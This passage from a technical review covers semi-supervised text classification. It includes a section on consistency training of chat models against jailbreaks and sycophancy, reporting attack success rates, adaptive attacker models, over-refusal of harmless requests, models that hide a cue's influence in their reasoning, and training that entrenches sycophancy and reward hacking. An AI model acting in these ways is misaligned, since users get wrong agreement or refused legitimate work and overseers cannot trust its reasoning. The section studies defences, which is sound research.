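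Continued pre-training did not keep its perfect record at the label counts left out of the comparison. With 20 labelled Amazon reviews and the full pool of 250,000 unlabelled ones, it scored 30.2%, compared with 32.1% for training on the labelled reviews alone.

When labels were very scarce, a bigger pool could make self-training worse. These are the scores on Yahoo with ten labelled questions, one per topic, where labels alone gave between 23.5% and 28.0%:

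| Unlabelled questions | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexMatch | 15.7 | 16.4 | 7.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Continued pre-training | 29.6 | 31.4 | 32.4 | 30.8 | 27.3 |

A classifier that put every question under the same topic would score 1.8%, so FlexMatch had almost reached the end point of the loop. On IMDB with four labels, several methods scored 33.3%, which is what a classifier gets by giving every review the same label. (Shi and colleagues describe this as random guessing, but guessing would score about 50%.)

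A developer would notice a collapse that complete, but a loss of a few points is harder to detect when nearly all the labels have gone into training. Shi and colleagues had validation sets of 2,000 to 50,000 labelled texts, which a developer with only 40 labels would not have. They also kept the categories roughly balanced, which avoided the rare categories that make pseudo-labels less reliable.

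### Pools from a different source

In another experiment the labelled and test texts came from one dataset and the pool from another. These are the results with 200 labels:

| Labelled and test texts | Pool | Labels only | FlexMatch | AdaMatch | Continued pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | IMDB | 90.3 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 91.8 |
| IMDB | Amazon | 90.3 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 90.3 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 90.3 |
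| SST-2 | SST-2 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 88.6 |
| SST-2 | Amazon | 86.8 | 61.8 | 56.0 | 89.4 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 86.8 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 89.1 |

Self-training lost more than 24 points when a teacher trained on single sentences labelled long reviews, apparently because it labelled them badly. Continued pre-training gained slightly from the same reviews, perhaps because they contain more varied language about films and products. Self-training kept its lead on IMDB when the unlabelled reviews came from Amazon, whose reviews resemble IMDB's.

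A comment filter that moves to a new platform faces a different shift, because its labels come from the old platform and its unlabelled text from the new one. Shi and colleagues simulated this with IMDB and SST-2, and both self-training methods dropped to 33%. Continued pre-training with 100 IMDB labels scored 89.6% on SST-2, higher than the 86.4% it reached with 100 labels from SST-2 itself. These shifts are mild, though, because both datasets contain English film reviews with the same two categories.

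### The 2020 study that favoured both

Sun, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Semi-supervised Learning for Text Classification Under Large-Scale Pretraining*, found that self-training and continued pre-training each improved accuracy, and that combining them improved it most. They collected a pool of 3.4 million IMDB reviews. A standard RoBERTa model trained on all 25,000 labelled examples was 95.2% accurate. Pseudo-labels raised this to 95.8%, as did pre-training on the pool, and the two together raised it to 96.3%.

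With 50 labels, standard RoBERTa was 80.7% accurate, compared with 85.9% for the best use of pseudo-labels and about 93.8% for pre-training on the unlabelled pool. Shi and colleagues found the opposite on IMDB. This may be because they had a much smaller pool and used stronger self-training methods than Sun and colleagues, who did not alter the texts.

Sun and colleagues also concluded that pre-training suits large pools and pseudo-labels suit small ones. This seems to conflict with the gains Shi and colleagues got from a few hundred texts, but the two studies started from different models. Sun and colleagues' main version began with random weights and had to learn English from the reviews, so it needed more than a million of them to overtake standard RoBERTa. Shi and colleagues used task-adaptive pre-training, which begins with a model that has already learned the language.

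The two studies also disagree about combining the strategies. On Yahoo with 500 labels, Shi and colleagues got 68.2% from AdaMatch after continued pre-training and 68.8% from continued pre-training alone. A likely reason is that Sun and colleagues had a more accurate teacher, which was right on about 95% of reviews, while a classifier trained on 500 Yahoo labels scores about 65%.

In the 2020 study by Sun and colleagues, accuracy rose or levelled off over five rounds of self-training for every number of labelled examples tested. Each round, they made a new selection of only the most confident pseudo-labels for each category, so a wrong label selected in one round could be dropped in a later one.

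### Training on the true labels last

Karisani (2024), in *Neural Networks Against (and For) Self-Training*, tries to limit the damage from noisy pseudo-labels with two changes to self-training. The first uses neural networks' tendency to forget earlier training. Each new model trains on the latest pseudo-labels first, because they are probably the noisiest, then on older ones, and finally on the true labels. A penalty keeps the last stage from erasing everything the model learned before.

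The second change replaces confidence as the test for accepting a pseudo-label. Two classifiers learn from different random samples of the training data, and each unlabelled text gets the score

((1 − H₁)(1 − H₂) + 0.0001) / (D + 0.0001)

H₁ and H₂ measure the two classifiers' uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and D measures how far their predictions differ. If both give a comment a 90% probability of being toxic, the score is about 2,800. If one gives 99% and the other 80%, the score is below 5, although the average confidence is almost the same. Agreement doesn't help if both classifiers have learned the same mistake, which is likely when a disguised spelling is missing from all the labelled texts.

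Karisani compared the new self-training method with continued pre-training on one task, which was to find reports of drug side effects among tweets, using BERT and 500 labels. F1 was 0.312 with labels alone, 0.335 with ordinary self-training, 0.352 with continued pre-training, 0.421 with the new method and 0.443 with the new method and continued pre-training together. Leaving out the special order of training lowered F1 by 0.064, and returning to plain confidence lowered it by 0.027. A careful form of self-training can therefore beat continued pre-training, at least on this task, where reports of side effects are rare. Collecting 10,000 suitable tweets by keyword for the unlabelled pool took about ten days.

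### Newer models

Recent results don't all favour continued pre-training. In *DECSELFMASK*, Ferrazzi, Merler and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to extract 136 facts from Italian emergency-department notes, such as whether a patient's heart rate was slow, normal or fast. They had about 440 labelled examples per fact and a pool of 1.9 million notes.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Answer written as text | Classification layer |
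|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 32.5 | 52.5 |
| Continued pre-training | 33.5 | 54.0 |
| Self-training | 47.8 | not tested |

Self-training raised macro F1 by 15.3 points and continued pre-training raised it by 1.0, whereas Shi and colleagues found continued pre-training more effective. But adding a classification layer raised it by 20 points without any unlabelled text, so self-training may mainly have compensated for a poor fine-tuning method. Ferrazzi and colleagues got the best result, 60.3, by hiding passages that the model treated as relevant to the task and training it to restore them. Hiding random passages gave 56.4.

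For image classifiers, *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning large pre-trained models on a few labelled examples often works as well as methods that also use unlabelled data. If the same holds for text, self-training and continued pre-training offer less benefit now than they did with RoBERTa.

A large language model can also replace the weak teacher. Ativo, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification*, sorting tweets from ten disasters into up to ten categories. With five labels per category, training on the labels alone gave a macro F1 of 0.423. Two small classifiers that trained each other scored 0.396 when they started from pseudo-labels by a teacher trained on those few labels, and 0.608 when they started from GPT-4o's labels. With 50 labels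 per category, ordinary self-training was the best method, at 0.655. GPT-4o scored 0.641 without any training on the task. The small classifiers trained with five labels per category therefore scored lower than their teacher, though they were cheaper to run.

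## Training language models to answer altered prompts consistently

A chat model acts as a classifier when it answers some requests and refuses others. In a jailbreak, an attacker surrounds a harmful request with misleading text, such as a fictional setting, to get the model to answer what it would normally refuse. Sycophancy is a milder failure, in which the model agrees with a user's wrong opinion although it answers correctly when the user gives no opinion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) trained chat models to treat these altered prompts like the plain ones, using each model's own earlier responses as the targets. Virtual adversarial training was an earlier form of this idea that perturbed embeddings instead of adding text.

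Chat models generate text, so these results apply to separate classifiers only by analogy. The equivalent for the comment filter would be to record its label for "Sword is an imbecile!" and train it to give disguised versions of the comment the same label. A chat model is trained to match a whole answer instead of a label, and an answer can be outdated or badly written as well as wrong.

### One question, two losses

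Suppose the plain prompt x asks what 2 + 2 is and offers the options (A) 5 and (B) 4. The altered prompt x′ adds "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before the same question.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the output. Before training starts, the original model answers the plain prompt. Its answer y, here "(B)", becomes the target for the altered prompt:

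loss = −log p(y | x′)

This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, summed over the words of longer answers. The method resembles Uesato and colleagues' use of fixed pseudo-labels for images, except that people choose the kinds of alteration instead of a program searching for the worst one.

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, ignores the answer. It works on the activations, the lists of numbers that represent each word after each layer of the network. Because the remark about A comes first, it affects the activations for every word of the question that follows. ACT trains the model to give those words the activations they had in the original model without the remark:

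loss = average of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h is the activation in the model being trained, and h₀ is the activation in the original model. The average runs over all layers and over the words that the two prompts share at the end. Meng and colleagues had to compare each text with others to stop their model from representing all texts alike. ACT avoids that problem because its targets come from the original model and never change.

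Irpan and colleagues first tried the idea without training. They overwrote the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, as it processed altered prompts, using its activations from the plain prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without this change. Overwriting the activations in a single layer gave 65%.

### Results on five models

For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained models on exam-style questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. For jailbreaks, they used 830 to 1,330 pairs of plain and altered requests per model, built from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The main test had 1,068 altered harmful requests. They also used 191 harmless requests that looked harmful to check whether the models wrongly refused them.

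Each cell gives the percentage for the untrained model, then after BCT, then after ACT. The last column averages two sets of harmless requests.

| Model | Chose the user's wrong answer | Answered altered harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1 / 38.3 / 36.0 | 54.4 / 2.1 / 16.9 | 17.5 / 20.2 / 18.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6 / 20.0 / 17.6 | 71.3 / 3.5 / 13.5 | 16.2 / 18.7 / 14.6 |
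| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9 / 26.0 / 26.7 | 88.8 / 33.7 / 72.4 | 6.2 / 10.8 / 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2 / 20.5 / 19.9 | 76.4 / 11.0 / 56.3 | 4.9 / 8.8 / 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0 / 10.8 / 13.3 | 67.8 / 2.9 / 52.2 | 6.2 / 24.5 / 11.7 |

The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy, but BCT was much better against jailbreaks. BCT's drawback was greatest on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused four times as many harmless requests after the training as before. A model that refused everything would have a perfect score against jailbreaks, just as the filter that labels everything harmless had an attack success rate of zero.

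The extra refusals arose partly because every training pair in the jailbreak experiment taught the model to refuse, and none taught it to answer a harmless request that looks suspicious. Developers usually include such requests in training, but Irpan and colleagues left them out to compare the methods in isolation. With some milder BCT settings, the model wrongly refused fewer requests but was also less protected against jailbreaks. The harmless test requests were chosen to be confusing, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than the table suggests.

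The two methods also changed the model in different ways. When Gemma 3 4B was trained to resist sycophancy, BCT moved the activations for plain and altered prompts further apart, while ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. Using both methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same results as BCT alone.

### Outdated answers as targets

In BCT, the developer generates new targets from the model that is about to be trained. Reusing answers from an older model could save effort, but Irpan and colleagues advise against it because the old answers may follow rules that the developer has since changed, and may be worse than what the current model can write.

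The sycophancy experiment supports the concern about quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when it learned from answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, but only to 89.1% when it learned from its own answers. But GPT-3.5-Turbo came from another developer, so a difference in style may have contributed to the larger drop.

On jailbreaks, training on old answers, from the previous generation of the same model family, was sometimes better than training on new ones. With old answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 15% of the harmless requests instead of 24.5%, but it also answered 11.2% of the altered harmful ones instead of 2.9%. Gemma 3 4B showed the opposite pattern, with an attack success rate of 3.9% for old answers and 33.7% for new ones, but more wrong refusals with old answers. MMLU accuracy was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with old answers on all three models tested.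 New answers therefore protect a model's general ability more reliably than they improve its decisions about what to refuse.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

BCT shows the model good answers but never corrects the answers it would actually give to altered prompts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write its own response to the altered prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain prompt, then scores each word w:

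score = log p(w | x′, earlier words) − log p₀(w | x, earlier words)

Suppose the model starts its response to a disguised harmful request with "Sure", a word it gave a probability of 50%. If the frozen copy gives that word 1% after the plain request, the score is ln(0.50/0.01) ≈ 3.9, and training makes the word less likely. The total score of a response, averaged over many responses, is the KL divergence between the model's responses to the altered prompt and the copy's responses to the plain one. On-policy training therefore minimises a consistency loss, as virtual adversarial training does, but calculates it over whole answers.

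For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained on just 100 harmful requests, each paired with an altered version. They tested the models with fixed attacks and then with adaptive ones. For the adaptive test, they trained a separate attack model against each defended model, rewarding it when it obtained a harmful answer. The attack model had eight sessions of up to five attempts per request, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

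The cells give percentages for the untrained model, BCT and on-policy training.

| Model | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Accuracy on mathematics | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 95 / 16.9 / 0.0 | 89.2 / 87.6 / 88.6 | 84.3 / 45.3 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 / 4.1 / 0.0 | 100 / 12.0 / 1.2 | 80.8 / 57.4 / 59.2 | 84.1 / 76.9 / 76.2 |
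| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2 / 0.0 / 1.1 | 94 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 90.6 / 6.8 / 88.4 | 74.1 / 10.2 / 62.1 |

After BCT, Qwen3-4B resisted every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on a sixth of the requests. The zero attack success rate on gpt-oss-20b is weak evidence of robustness, because BCT had badly damaged the model. It scored 3.5% on a four-option multiple-choice science test, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must usually have failed to give an answer.

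On-policy training resisted the adaptive attacks much better, but it sometimes reduced performance on other tasks by more than the "minimal" amount described in the paper's title. Qwen3-8B lost more than 21 points on mathematics, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 on following instructions. The attacks' near-zero success rates may also overstate the method's robustness, because the attack model learns from its successes and had few to learn from. A stronger attacker might find weaknesses that this one missed.

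The comparison with BCT was not quite even either. Han and colleagues trained BCT on jailbreaks with a learning rate ten times as high and went over the 100 pairs five to nine times, whereas Irpan and colleagues went over their larger sets once. Some of the damage may therefore come from those settings rather than BCT itself.

The sycophancy experiment used much more data, 14,222 pairs made from 4,998 questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models became more likely to choose it. Averaged over three models, the increase was 9.7 percentage points before training, 5.5 after BCT and 2.4 after on-policy training.

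### Where in the network to enforce consistency

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared BCT and ACT with two new methods. One matches the attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others. The other matches the values inside the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately after attention has combined information across words. All four methods left the original weights frozen and trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights.

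These are averages over five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

| Training | Effect of a suggested wrong answer | Agreement with users' opinions | Success of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 points | 90% | 35% |
| BCT | 32.3 points | 79% | 36% |
| ACT | 0.4 points | 80% | not tested |
| Attention weights | 2.7 points | 84% | 27% |
| Feed-forward values | 3.5 points | 84% | 37% |

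ACT and the attention method almost eliminated sycophancy on multiple-choice questions. They reduced it much less on a test in which users describe themselves and ask for an opinion, where a model without sycophancy would agree with the user about 50% of the time. Learning to ignore one sentence before a multiple-choice question evidently doesn't teach a model to ignore what users say about themselves. BCT's average on the opinion test depends mostly on one model, Gemma 3 27B, whose agreement fell from 92% to 46%.

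Gautam and colleagues' results for BCT contradict those of Irpan and colleagues, even on the same models. On Gemma 3 27B, Irpan and colleagues cut jailbreak success from 76.4% to 11.0%, whereas Gautam and colleagues found that it rose from 49% to 51%. Gautam and colleagues trained adapters for that model on 164 harmful requests, compared with the 830 or more pairs that Irpan and colleagues used. But Han and colleagues also trained adapters, with only 100 requests, and BCT stopped nearly all of their fixed attacks. Neither the adapters nor the small dataset alone can therefore explain the failure. The strength of the training and the choice of altered prompts probably matter too, but no experiment has separated these factors.

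Matching attention gave the best average protection against jailbreaks, but it made Qwen3-4B more vulnerable. That model answered 6% of the altered harmful requests before training and 27% afterwards. A developer whose model already resists most attacks could therefore lose protection by using this method.

The position of the misleading text also limits methods that train a model's internal activations. In one type of attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer. The models process text from left to right, so these words can't affect the activations for the prompt that precedes them. Those activations are the same with or without the attack, which leaves ACT no difference to correct. BCT, which trains the output, reduced the extra compliance caused by such attacks from an average of 44 percentage points to zero on the two models tested.

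### Matching the decision alone

BCT trains a model to produce the same words after both prompts, although only the decision needs to match. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that after BCT, models that still followed a misleading cue mentioned it less often, which would make the cue's influence harder to notice for a person reading their reasoning. On gpt-oss-20b, BCT also did not reduce the average influence of five kinds of cue that were absent from training.

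Their alternative compares how often the model makes a particular choice after each prompt. Suppose it picks the user's wrong option in 40% of its answers to the altered question and 5% of its answers to the plain one. Each answer to the altered question then earns

reward = −(0.40 − 0.05) × (t − 0.40)

where t is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Following the cue earns −0.21 and ignoring it earns +0.14, whatever else the answer contains. On the unfamiliar cues, this method did as well as BCT on one model and better on the other, and it mostly left the models' habit of mentioning the cue intact. It used 64 questions where BCT used 2,048, but needed 128 answers to each version of every question. A classifier gives only a decision, so this is the closest of the chat-model methods to the consistency losses used on classifiers.

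### When the original answer is wrong

Like virtual adversarial training, these methods preserve the mistakes a model makes on unaltered inputs. If a model answers a plainly worded harmful request, BCT trains it to answer the disguised versions as well.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested this by first giving open models specific faults. To make a model sycophantic, they fine-tuned it on conversations in which users proposed correct answers and the model confirmed them. The model then tended to confirm wrong answers too. Consistency training paired plain questions, such as what the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is, with versions in which the user proposed a wrong answer (14 instead of 7).

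Sycophancy rose by an average of 18.8 percentage points after ACT and 10.0 after BCT. ACT reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs and BCT in 7 of 20, so the evidence of harm is much stronger for ACT. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting models. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic and often showed this fault in their responses to plain prompts, whereas the models in the earlier study usually answered plain prompts well.

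The same methods nearly always reduced another fault, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. ACT reduced it by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that vary from prompt to prompt and strengthens those that stay the same. A comment filter that mislabels "knucklehead" in every context has a fault that stays the same.

### What people still have to prepare

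These methods don't require human-written answers, but someone has to find prompts that the model already handles correctly. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were altered. This filter works because every request in HarmBench is harmful, so refusal is always correct. In effect, the people who compiled HarmBench had already labelled the requests. With an unsorted log of user requests, the filter could not distinguish a correct refusal from a wrong one.

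The filter also discards many requests. Gautam and colleagues started with 400 harmful requests, each in four altered versions, and kept between 65 and 175 depending on the model. They kept the fewest for the most resistant model, so the supply of training data shrinks as a model improves. Han and colleagues found that some of their ready-made jailbreaks didn't work on the untrained models, so they generated new ones until more than 90% of the training requests had a successful attack.

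Training targets need checking even when the model has just written them. For gpt-oss-20b, Han and colleagues removed nearly 2,000 of the 14,222 sycophancy pairs, mostly because the model had reached its length limit before finishing. The program had stored those answers without any separate reasoning. Training on them taught the model to skip reasoning, which made it collapse.

Finally, the altered prompt must still call for the same response as the plain one. In one of Africa and Mani's plain prompts, a user asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the altered version adds that the user will accept significant risks for higher returns. A good adviser might take that willingness into account. A model trained to give both users the same answer could learn to ignore what people say about their circumstances, and Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to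 ignore too much.

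## Selecting and filtering an unlabelled pool

Most of the experiments so far used pools that other people had already sorted, but a developer who starts with raw messages has to sort them first. If nobody annotates the pool, this involves seven tasks, besides screening for text planted to corrupt the training.

| Job | What a program can do | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Find relevant text | Search by keyword or by similarity to labelled examples | The pool teaches the classifier little, or lacks the wording attackers use |
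| Check rights and privacy | Find email addresses, phone numbers and account names | The developer may have to delete the pool and retrain |
| Remove duplicates and test texts | Nearly everything, once someone sets the rule | Repeated texts count too heavily, and test results look too good |
| Discard text outside the categories | Most of it, using a classifier trained on labelled examples | Irrelevant texts get pseudo-labels, or unusual but relevant ones disappear |
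| Balance the categories | Select texts by predicted category | The classifier neglects the rare category or learns from false examples of it |
| Choose which pseudo-labels to trust | Score and rank them | Errors reinforce themselves, or only easy texts remain |
| Keep a labelled set for checking | Draw the sample, which people then label | All the other mistakes may go unnoticed |

Relevant unlabelled text can be hard to find. Sosea and Caragea (2022), in *Leveraging Training Dynamics and Self-Training for Text Classification*, wanted additional text for eight datasets but gave up on two, one of short factual questions and one of example sentences from linguistics publications. For a dataset of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, they used a general Reddit archive because the dataset's creators hadn't said which forums the comments came from.

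A person has to decide whether the law and the platform's terms allow training on users' messages. A program can find personal details such as phone numbers, but masking them automatically can damage the data, for example if the program mistakes "imbec1le" for an account name.

Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but removing near-duplicates requires a rule for how similar two texts can be. A rule that suits news articles might delete "Sword is an imbec1le!" because the pool already contains "Sword is an imbecile!", even though such pairs show how people disguise insults. The rule should be stricter for texts that resemble those in the test set, because near-copies can inflate the results, as near-copies of test images did for Uesato and colleagues.

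### A rare category in a large pool

Balancing the categories and choosing pseudo-labels become much harder when one category is rare. Suppose a pool of 100,000 messages contains 1,000 malicious ones. A classifier that catches 90% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 900 malicious messages and 1,980 harmless ones, so most of its malicious pseudo-labels would be wrong. A stricter threshold might catch only 60% but wrongly flag 0.1%, which would give 600 correct malicious labels and 99 wrong ones.

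| Threshold | Malicious messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Flags that are correct | Malicious messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 1,980 | 31% | 100 |
| Strict | 600 | 99 | 86% | 400 |

The share of correct flags is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)w)

where π is the share of malicious messages in the pool, c the share of them that the classifier catches, and w the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. If half the pool were malicious, the ordinary threshold would give 98% correct flags. Results from balanced benchmarks can therefore make pseudo-labels look far more reliable than they would be in a raw pool.

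The strict threshold removes most of the false flags, but it also discards 400 malicious messages. These are probably the least familiar ones, because a classifier tends to have low confidence on wording it hasn't seen. They are also the examples most useful for training it to resist new attacks. If the developer treats every unflagged message as harmless, the 400 will also be mislabelled. They make up only 0.4% of the harmless set, but they may include most of the disguised malicious messages.

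A little annotation would help a great deal here. At ten seconds per message, one person could read all 2,880 messages flagged at the ordinary threshold in eight hours and confirm that 900 are malicious. Reading the remaining 97,120 messages to find the other 100 would take about 270 hours.

### Text from outside the categories

A raw pool also contains texts that belong to none of the categories. For a classifier that sorts news by topic, these might be recipes or advertisements. *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Adversarial Disagreement Maximization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines how to train on such a mixture. The survey *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025) describes several ways to detect such texts, such as measuring how far a text is from known examples or how densely other texts surround it.

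Researchers disagree about how much harm is done by unlabelled examples from classes that are absent from the labelled data. Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *Diversify and Conquer* that such examples considerably reduce the performance of methods that learn from unlabelled data. He, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* that earlier tests changed two things at once. Those tests kept the pool size fixed, so raising the share of unseen-class examples from zero to 60% in a pool of 10,000 also cut the number of relevant examples from 10,000 to 4,000, which could explain the drop in accuracy.

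He and colleagues kept the relevant images in the pool fixed and added only outside images. With 100 labelled CIFAR-10 images, training on the labels alone gave 61.7% accuracy. Adding all the available outside images lowered the accuracy of nine of the ten standard methods they tested. Plain pseudo-labelling lost only 2.3 points, but FixMatch fell from 61.2% to 36.5% and FreeMatch from 76.0% to 44.0%. The tenth method stayed at about 62% whatever the pool contained, so it gained almost nothing from the relevant images.

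He and colleagues conclude that outside images don't necessarily do harm, and six of the ten methods still did better than training on labelled data alone when the pool included every outside image. But in their experiment, these images could also do serious damage even when no relevant examples were lost, and the results depended heavily on the training method.

### An entropy filter

In *USE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) adopted this design to test a filter on text as well as images. For text, they trained RoBERTa to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews from 250 labelled reviews, 50 per rating. They kept the number of unlabelled Yelp reviews fixed and added IMDB film reviews or AG News articles until these made up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the unlabelled pool.

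The filter, whose full name is Uncertainty Structure Estimation, runs before the main training:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled reviews alone.
2. Have it predict the rating of every text in the pool, and calculate the entropy of each prediction, −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the five ratings.
3. Estimate how common each entropy value is in the pool, as a smooth curve.
4. Compare the curve with a flat line, which represents a pool where all entropy values are equally common.
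5. Find the lowest entropy at which the curve drops below the line, and discard every text with a higher entropy.

Entropy measures how uncertain a classifier's prediction is. It is zero when the classifier assigns all the probability to one rating, 0.33 when it assigns 90% to one rating and 10% to another, and 1.61 when it assigns 20% to each of the five.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 texts and the range of entropies is divided into ten equal bands. The flat line is then at 100 texts per band. If the lowest four bands contain 300, 200, 120 and 80 texts, the curve crosses the line between the third and fourth bands. The filter cuts there and keeps about 620 texts.

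The rule does not require anyone to choose a threshold, but it discards texts even from a clean pool. The bands must average 100 texts, so if some are above the line, others must be below it. If a poor first classifier is unsure about nearly everything, the filter could instead keep most of the uncertain texts, because the curve starts below the line and may not drop through it until after their peak.

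Uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to relevance. A Yelp review on the border between four and five stars has an entropy of about 0.69. The classifier may confidently give one star to a scathing film review, in which case the filter would rank the film review above the Yelp review.

Training on labelled data alone gave an accuracy of 59.92%. The table shows the accuracy of four methods that also used the unlabelled pool, averaged over the clean pool and the four levels of contamination.

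| Method | With IMDB, unfiltered | With IMDB, filtered | With AG News, unfiltered | With AG News, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | 59.68% | 59.71% | 59.78% | 59.71% |
| FixMatch | 61.87% | 62.01% | 61.62% | 62.33% |
| FlexMatch | 62.06% | 62.23% | 62.30% | 62.19% |
| UDA | 61.80% | 61.85% | 61.75% | 62.31% |

Plain pseudo-labelling gained nothing from the pool, filtered or not. The other methods gained about two points, and the filter changed their results by between −0.11 and +0.71 points. (The paper's prose compares filtered results for AG News with unfiltered ones for IMDB, which makes the two gains it cites look slightly smaller than they were.)

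Even the largest gain may be partly due to chance. The IMDB and AG News experiments each included a run with no outside text, and the two runs should have given the same result. For UDA with the filter, they differed by 0.69 points (62.18% and 62.87%). The averages in the table are less noisy than single runs, but Chen and colleagues' evidence for a benefit on text is still weak.

The filter could recover little accuracy because contamination never lowered a method's accuracy by more than about a point, even when outside texts outnumbered the Yelp reviews by four to one. Shi and colleagues saw much larger losses with pools from a different source, but in their pools the outside reviews replaced the relevant texts. The contrast supports He and colleagues' point that losing relevant examples and adding irrelevant ones are different problems.

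### The stronger results on images

Chen and colleagues write that the filter "consistently improves accuracy and robustness", a claim based mainly on their image experiments. They use "robustness" to mean that ordinary accuracy stays stable as the pool gets dirtier, and they did not test any of the classifiers against adversarial attacks.

Filtering produced some large gains on images. With 200 labelled CIFAR-100 images, it raised the average accuracy of virtual adversarial training from 61.8% to 71.5% when the out-of-distribution images in the pool were photographs of other everyday objects. When they were house numbers, it raised the average accuracy of MixMatch, a method that blends images and their labels, from 54.3% to 66.0%, but training on the labelled images alone gave 64.7%. FixMatch, FlexMatch and UDA already ignore images on which the model has low confidence, and the filter made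 all three slightly worse when the pool contained house numbers.

With 1,000 labels, filtering improved every method, by 0.5 to 2.7 points on average, but some of this improvement did not come from removing outside images. When the outside images showed everyday objects, FixMatch gained an average of 1.8 points, and more than half of that average came from the pool with no outside images. With that pool, accuracy rose from 79.4% without the filter to 85.4% with it. The unfiltered result was oddly low, since unfiltered accuracy was 84.9% when outside images made up a fifth of the pool.

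The filter added only about 5% to the running time in one image experiment, so a developer could reasonably try it if they have enough labelled texts to tell whether it helped.

### When accuracy hides a problem

Ordinary accuracy may not reveal that a pool is harming the model. Four of the same researchers made this argument in August 2026 in *C-Score* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes several measurements to take during training. The most informative one tracks whether predictions pile up in a few categories:

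concentration = Σ p̄ log(K p̄)

Here K is the number of categories, and p̄ is the average probability that the model gives a category across the unlabelled examples. The sum runs over the categories. The index is zero if all categories have the same average probability. With two categories, it is 0.37 if the average probabilities are 90% and 10%.

The experiments used only images. With 40 labelled CIFAR-10 images, FixMatch was 71.3% accurate when the unlabelled pool was clean and 70.5% accurate when half of it was images of house numbers. Results varied by 4 to 6 points between runs, so the 0.8-point difference means little. Yet the concentration index rose from 0.143 to 0.552, which Chen, Fu and colleagues interpret as a hidden deterioration of the model.

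A less worrying possibility is that the model assigned most of the house numbers to one or two classes, which would raise the index because it covers the whole pool. Few of the predictions for house numbers affected the training, because these images were only about 3% as likely as relevant ones to pass FixMatch's confidence threshold.

The concentration index also barely reflected the largest loss of accuracy. When half the pool came from CIFAR-100, whose classes resemble those of CIFAR-10, FlexMatch's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 64.3%, but the index rose only from 0.018 to 0.052. With house numbers, the index rose to 0.285, although accuracy fell less, to 69.4%. Images from outside the target classes seem to do more harm when they resemble those classes, because the model spreads them plausibly over several classes.

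For a moderation filter, the index would need a different reference point. A pool in which 1% of messages are malicious should have a concentration of about 0.64, and a value near zero would mean the filter was flagging half the messages. A developer could inspect the pool when the index changes suddenly, but would need labels to find out what had gone wrong.

### Selection by training dynamics

Confidence thresholds judge a pseudo-label by the model's prediction at one moment. Sosea and Caragea instead measure how a model responds to the label over the course of training. In each pass through the data they calculate a margin, the score for the assigned category minus the highest score for any other. They then average the margins:

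average margin = (1/T) Σ (score for the pseudo-label − highest other score)

where T is the number of passes.

Suppose a comment containing "knucklehead" has the wrong pseudo-label "harmless". At first, the model leans towards "toxic" because of what it learns from other comments, so the margin is negative. Later it may memorise the label. Over five passes the margins might be −3, −2, −1, 0.5 and 1.5, an average of −0.8. By the last pass the model gives "harmless" a probability of 82%, which would satisfy many confidence thresholds, but the low average still reflects the earlier conflict between the label and what the model learned from other comments.

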